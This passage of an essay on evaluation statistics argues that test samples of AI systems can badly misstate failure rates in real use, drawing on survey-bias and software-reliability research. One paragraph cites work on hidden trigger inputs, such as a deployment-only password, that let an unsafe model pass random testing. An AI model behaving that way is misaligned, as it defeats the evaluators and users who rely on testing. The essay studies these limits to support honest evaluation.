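In general, if a share ε of the target population lies outside the frame and the rate inside it is μ, the true rate can be anywhere from (1 − ε)μ to (1 − ε)μ + ε. An evaluator who reports the midpoint limits the worst possible error to ε/2, which is 500 per million here. A confidence interval that contains the true rate in 95% of runs under A and also under B must contain both rates in at least 90% of runs, so it has to be at least ε wide in those runs, regardless of the number of tests. The average weight, Pareto k and agreement between runs are also computed from the sample, so they look equally good in both populations.

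A system that gets 99.99% of familiar requests right may well be unlikely to fail on every unfamiliar one, as it does in population B, but the sample contains no evidence for this because it includes no requests from outside the frame. Evaluators can widen the frame by writing requests with attached files and running the system on them, provided they think of attached files in the first place. This is worth doing because it shows how the system handles such requests, but it doesn't show how common they are in real use. If the system fails on all of them, the failure rate depends almost entirely on ε.

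The problem remains if the frame contains a few of the troublesome inputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers "trigger" inputs that make up a small share a of the test distribution and a larger share b of real use. One example is a car tested mostly in dry weather and then driven in a snowy region. Suppose a safe model handles every trigger correctly, an unsafe one fails on every trigger, and the two are otherwise identical. After m random tests, any estimate of the failure rate in use has an expected error of at least

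(b/4)(1 − a)ᵐ

for at least one of the two models. The last factor is the chance that none of the tests contains a trigger. If triggers make up one in a million tests and 1% of real use, the expected error after 10,000 tests is at least about 2,500 failures per million.

This result assumes that evaluators draw their tests at random. If they can write any input, triggers that are common in real use are harder to hide from them. Srivastava's proof for that case relies on a cryptographic secret, such as a password available only in deployment. Evaluators can test a car in snow because snow isn't secret, but they still don't know how often its buyers will drive in snow.

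Evaluators who can see real requests but can't grade the responses need further assumptions to estimate the failure rate. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without labels, estimating accuracy on a new population is impossible without assumptions about how it differs from the old one. Take a filter that marks every message with a link as spam. In the test data, half the messages are spam, and links appear in 90% of spam and 30% of other mail, so the filter is wrong 20% of the time. In real use, the evaluators see that the share of messages with links has risen from 60% to 84%, but they don't know which messages are spam. Two explanations fit what they can see. If a message with a link is as likely to be spam as before, and so is a message without one, the filter is now wrong 23% of the time. If spam has become more common, but links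 are as common as before within spam and within other mail, the filter is wrong only 12% of the time.

### From known populations to an unknown one

Validation has the same limit, because a sampler's error depends on where a population's failures lie, and testing on a reference population measures the error only for that population's failures. In the million-request example, suppose evaluators had validated the sampler only on a population whose failures were all in the risky group. They would have seen excellent results however often they repeated the test, and would not have learned that the sampler makes large errors when failures are scattered.

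Such results carry over only if the unknown population shares the features that made the sampler work. Kim and colleagues' sampler saved the most where failures clustered on a few numbers. Reichherzer and colleagues' extrapolation needs the logarithm of the failure rate to fall at a nearly constant speed. An evaluator can't confirm either feature for a new system without finding many of its failures.

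Success on many varied populations is still evidence, and under ideal conditions its strength can be calculated. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how far to trust a method of building software that has always worked before. If every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and nobody has any prior idea of that chance, then after n successes in n trials the expected chance of another is

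(n + 1)/(n + 2).

A sampler that had passed on 20 reference populations would have a 21/22, or about 95%, chance of passing on the next one, assuming all 21 are random draws from the same collection. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a new software product may differ from the old ones in some important way, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two products are.

Reference populations for samplers are not chosen at random. Researchers need to know the failure rate in each population, so they favour failures that are common, planted or easy to recognise. They may also leave out cases in which they saw no failures, as Kim and colleagues and Angell and colleagues did, although evaluators most need a good sampler in those cases. Twenty successes are therefore strong evidence that the program has no major bugs and that the estimator works for the kinds of failure in the reference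 populations. They are much weaker evidence about rarer failures of unknown form, and nobody can calculate how much weaker.

### Assumptions that give a bounded answer

Evaluators can get a range for the failure rate if they assume something about how real use differs from the test. Suppose they know the rate in the frame is 20 per 100,000.

One could assume a limit on the total variation distance between real use and the test. If that distance is at most δ, the probability of any set of inputs differs by at most δ between the two, and so does the failure rate. If the test failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a δ of 1% allows a real rate anywhere from zero to 1,001 per 100,000. Guaranteeing that the real rate is within 10% of the test rate would require a δ of one in a million, and nobody could plausibly claim that two sets of user requests are that similar.

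A limit on ratios works better for rare failures. Suppose no input is more than three times as common, or three times as rare, in use as in the test. Each failing input then contributes between a third of its measured share and three times that share, and so does the total:

20/3 ≈ 7 ≤ rate in use ≤ 3 × 20 = 60.

The range shrinks in proportion to the rate, so 1 failure per 100,000 becomes 0.33 to 3. Both ends are arithmetically plausible. At 20 failures per 100,000, tripling the frequency of every failing input would take only 0.04% of real use away from the other inputs. Sampling error widens the range further. If the 20 failures came from 100,000 tests, the 95% interval for the frame is about 12 to 31 per 100,000, and the range for real use becomes 4 to 93.

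Inputs that never occur in the frame have an infinite ratio and need separate treatment. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) uses a survey of homeless people, in which interviewers could find only some of the participants six months later, to show how economists handle a similar gap. Charles Manski showed that when outcomes have known limits, analysts can still give a range for the average by letting the missing outcomes take every possible value. To get a single figure, they have to add an assumption, such as that the missing people resemble the participants who were found and have the same background.

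| Assumption about real use | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance at most 1% | 0 to 1,020 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.01% | 10 to 30 |
| No input more than three times as common or as rare | 7 to 60 |
| 2% of use lies outside the frame, the rest matches it | 19.6 to 2,020 |
| The same, and failures outside are at most ten times as common | 19.6 to 23.6 |

The last two rows show that an assumption about unseen requests can cut the upper end of the range by a factor of more than 80 without any additional tests.

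Statisticians make similar assumptions about surveys whose participants had unknown chances of selection. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) starts with a method that lets each person's chance vary freely between two fixed limits. It then narrows the resulting range of possible means by assuming that the outcomes have a regular distribution, such as a symmetric one, and applies this to the test scores of Aymara students in Chile. The added assumption doesn't help with failure rates, because pass-or-fail outcomes take only two values and their distribution has no shape to make assumptions about.

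Data alone can't confirm either the distance or the factor of three. A sample from the frame contains no information about frequencies in real use. A sample of real use could refute the factor of three, for example by showing that legal requests are ten times as common as in the frame. But it couldn't confirm that limit, which has to hold for every input, including those too rare to appear in the sample. A group that makes up three in a million requests has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. Evaluators with a million graded requests from real use could also measure the failure rate directly, so they wouldn't need the limit, at least until the traffic changed.

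For five models, most of the rates estimated from WildChat were within a factor of 11 of the real ones, so an evaluator could reasonably guess that the same will hold for a sixth. That guess depends on the sixth model and its users resembling the earlier ones.

The newest statistical guarantees require the same knowledge. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a running upper limit on the chance that the next output shows a new type of failure. The limit stays valid however often developers check it before deciding to stop testing. The basic version assumes independent draws from the deployment distribution. An extension allows a different test distribution, but developers must know the ratio between the two distributions and an upper limit on it.

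### Large samples that are not random

Evaluators with a huge log may feel that its size makes up for its not being a random sample. A formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 shows why it doesn't. For any sample, random or not, the error of the sample average is exactly

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation across the population between the outcome and being in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ within roughly 1/√N of zero, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, but other ways of collecting data do not guarantee this.

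*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) applied the formula to surveys about COVID-19 vaccination. One survey recruited people through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week. Another, by the US Census Bureau, had about 75,000 in each round. By May 2021, these two surveys overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively.

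For the Facebook survey, with about 255 million adults in the country and a true share of around 60%, the formula gives

0.17 = ρ × 31.9 × 0.49, so ρ ≈ 0.011.

A correlation of 0.011 would be negligible in most research, but random sampling would have kept it near 0.00006. The typical error of a random sample is σ/√n, so a random sample of (0.49/0.17)², or about eight people, would typically have the same 17-point error. The usual formula would have put the survey's margin of error at 0.2 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because a larger sample makes analysts more confident in the wrong answer. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, where states with larger samples had larger errors in the predicted vote for Donald Trump.

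Failure rates are at least as vulnerable. Suppose a company has 100 million conversations, and an evaluator receives the million that users agreed to share. The true failure rate is 100 per million, but users are half as likely to share a conversation in which the system failed. The evaluator will find a rate of about 50 per million. In Meng's formula, ρ is about −0.0005, and the million conversations estimate the failure rate only about as accurately as 40,000 randomly chosen ones would. If users shared ten million conversations in the same way, the evaluator would still find about 50 per million.

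The formula explains an error but can't be used to correct it. The sample has no data on people outside it, so ρ can't be estimated from the sample alone, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) notes. Analysts have to calculate ρ from the true average. Bradley and colleagues could do this because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published vaccination counts, though these may contain errors, and pollsters can do it after an election. For an AI system, the true average is the failure rate in deployment, which is the quantity evaluators are trying to estimate.

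### The debate over software reliability

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described how to build an operational profile, a quantitative description of how people will use a system, and how to choose tests accordingly. The operational profile is equivalent to the target population. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) observes that knowing the profile exactly before release is difficult, if not impossible.

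Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program has no single reliability. The same operating system, for example, can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They add that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same case for AI. In one evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see an error rate of about 16%. With the opposite ratio, it would be about 38%.

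Even a perfect profile would leave a problem with very rare failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure on a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from tests without failures. If testers start with no knowledge of the failure rate and see none in t₀ hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is

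t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. Stronger claims must depend on what testers believed before the test.

Engineers had hoped to get round this by having separate teams write three versions of a program and making the system follow the majority. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli consider a case where joint failures really occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have a 92% chance of showing none, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate more than 300-fold. An experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs had already found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

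Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute such an assumption when failures are common enough to observe, but can't confirm it when failures are too rare to observe. Similarly, testing a sampler on failures that occur once in 1,000 cases can show that it is bad, but can't establish that a sampler that passes will still work when failures occur once in a million cases.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence, and deny that they had set a fixed one. Cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible by then, but the doubt shifted to whether the test equipment and the procedure for recognising failures could be trusted.

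Later work calculates how much a mismatch between tests and use can raise the upper limit on a failure rate. The UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station has a computer that shuts down the reactor in an emergency, and engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) divides such emergencies into classes. If the computer passes every test, the upper limit is roughly the rule-of-three limit multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share of real emergencies to its share of the tests.

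In their example, 3,000 tests cover five classes, and the rarest class gets only six tests, or 0.2%. If use matches the tests, the upper limit is 1 failure per 1,000. If the rarest class really makes up 10.2% of use, the ratio is 51, and the limit rises to about 51 per 1,000, or 40 by an exact calculation. Extra tests provide good protection:

| Extra tests | Worst upper limit if any class gains 10 percentage points |
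|---|---|
| None | 40 per 1,000 |
| 300 on the rarest class | 2.2 per 1,000 |
| 300 on each of the five classes | 1.0 per 1,000 |

AI evaluators could copy this by testing rare types of request more often than they expect to need. This protects only against changes in how often the listed types occur, and it assumes that the chance of failure within each type is the same in use as in the test. The legal questions in a test, for example, may be easier than the ones users ask. A list of everything people might ask a chatbot would also be much less complete than an engineer's list of the emergencies a reactor might have.

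*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) derives a limit on a program's failure rate from how often each segment of its code runs. In some cases, the limit holds however the program's use changes. The method has no obvious equivalent for a language model, which runs much the same code whatever the request.

### Three ways to report the result

Suppose an evaluator has found 20 failures in 100,000 tests, all from text-only conversations, and a company wants to know how often its system will fail after release.

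The evaluator could report the rate only for the frame, for example 20 failures per 100,000 text-only conversations from a stated period, with a 95% interval of 12 to 31. Apart from sampling error and the grader's mistakes, this is correct whatever real use turns out to be. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions of use as part of the claim, so a rate without them would be incomplete. Zhao's hypothetical example of a full claim names the customers, the software version, the type of conversation, the severity of failure and the required upper limit. The main objection is that the company asked about deployment. Its managers will probably apply the number to deployment anyway, and someone may leave out the conditions when copying it into a summary.

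A range under stated assumptions comes closer to answering the company's question. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates reliability for a given pattern of use from a set of starting beliefs and reports the range of results. Zhao suggests using sets of plausible usage patterns too. Readers who find an assumption too optimistic can replace it with their own. But the width of the range may depend more on the assumption than on the tests. An evaluator under pressure could choose a factor of three because ten gave an unwelcome answer. Readers may also mistake the range for a confidence interval, although the factor of three has no 95% guarantee.

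It helps to report how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. If the company can accept 100 failures per 100,000 and the evaluator measured 20, the true rate could be five times the estimate, or about three times the top of the interval, before it passed the limit. The rate would also reach the limit if 0.08% of real use lay outside the frame and failed every time. The company's engineers may have a view on whether that is possible, even if they have none on total variation distance.

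The evaluator could also decline to give a deployment rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development measurements, because the available methods did not deserve confidence. The vaccination surveys are a good argument for this position, since a precise but badly biased estimate can be worse than none. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect oppose such figures altogether and consider them a temptation to self-delusion.

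Without an estimate of the failure rate, somebody still has to decide whether to release the system, and will do so with an unstated guess about that rate. Littlewood and Strigini found people using the impossibility of proving very low failure rates to defend certification rules for aircraft software that required no such proof. They reply that anyone who argues for relying on good engineering practice instead is making a claim about how often systems built that way will fail, which still involves probabilities.

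The failure rate for the frame is always worth publishing, because any range or later comparison with deployment starts from it. A range for deployment is defensible if repeated comparisons with real use support the assumed factor and the evaluator has some evidence about requests outside the frame. Without evidence about those requests, a small gap in the frame can matter more than all the test results. If 2% of users attach files and nobody has tested the system on attachments, the untested share is 100 times the measured failure rate. The evaluator should then decline to give a deployment rate until someone has tested attachments.
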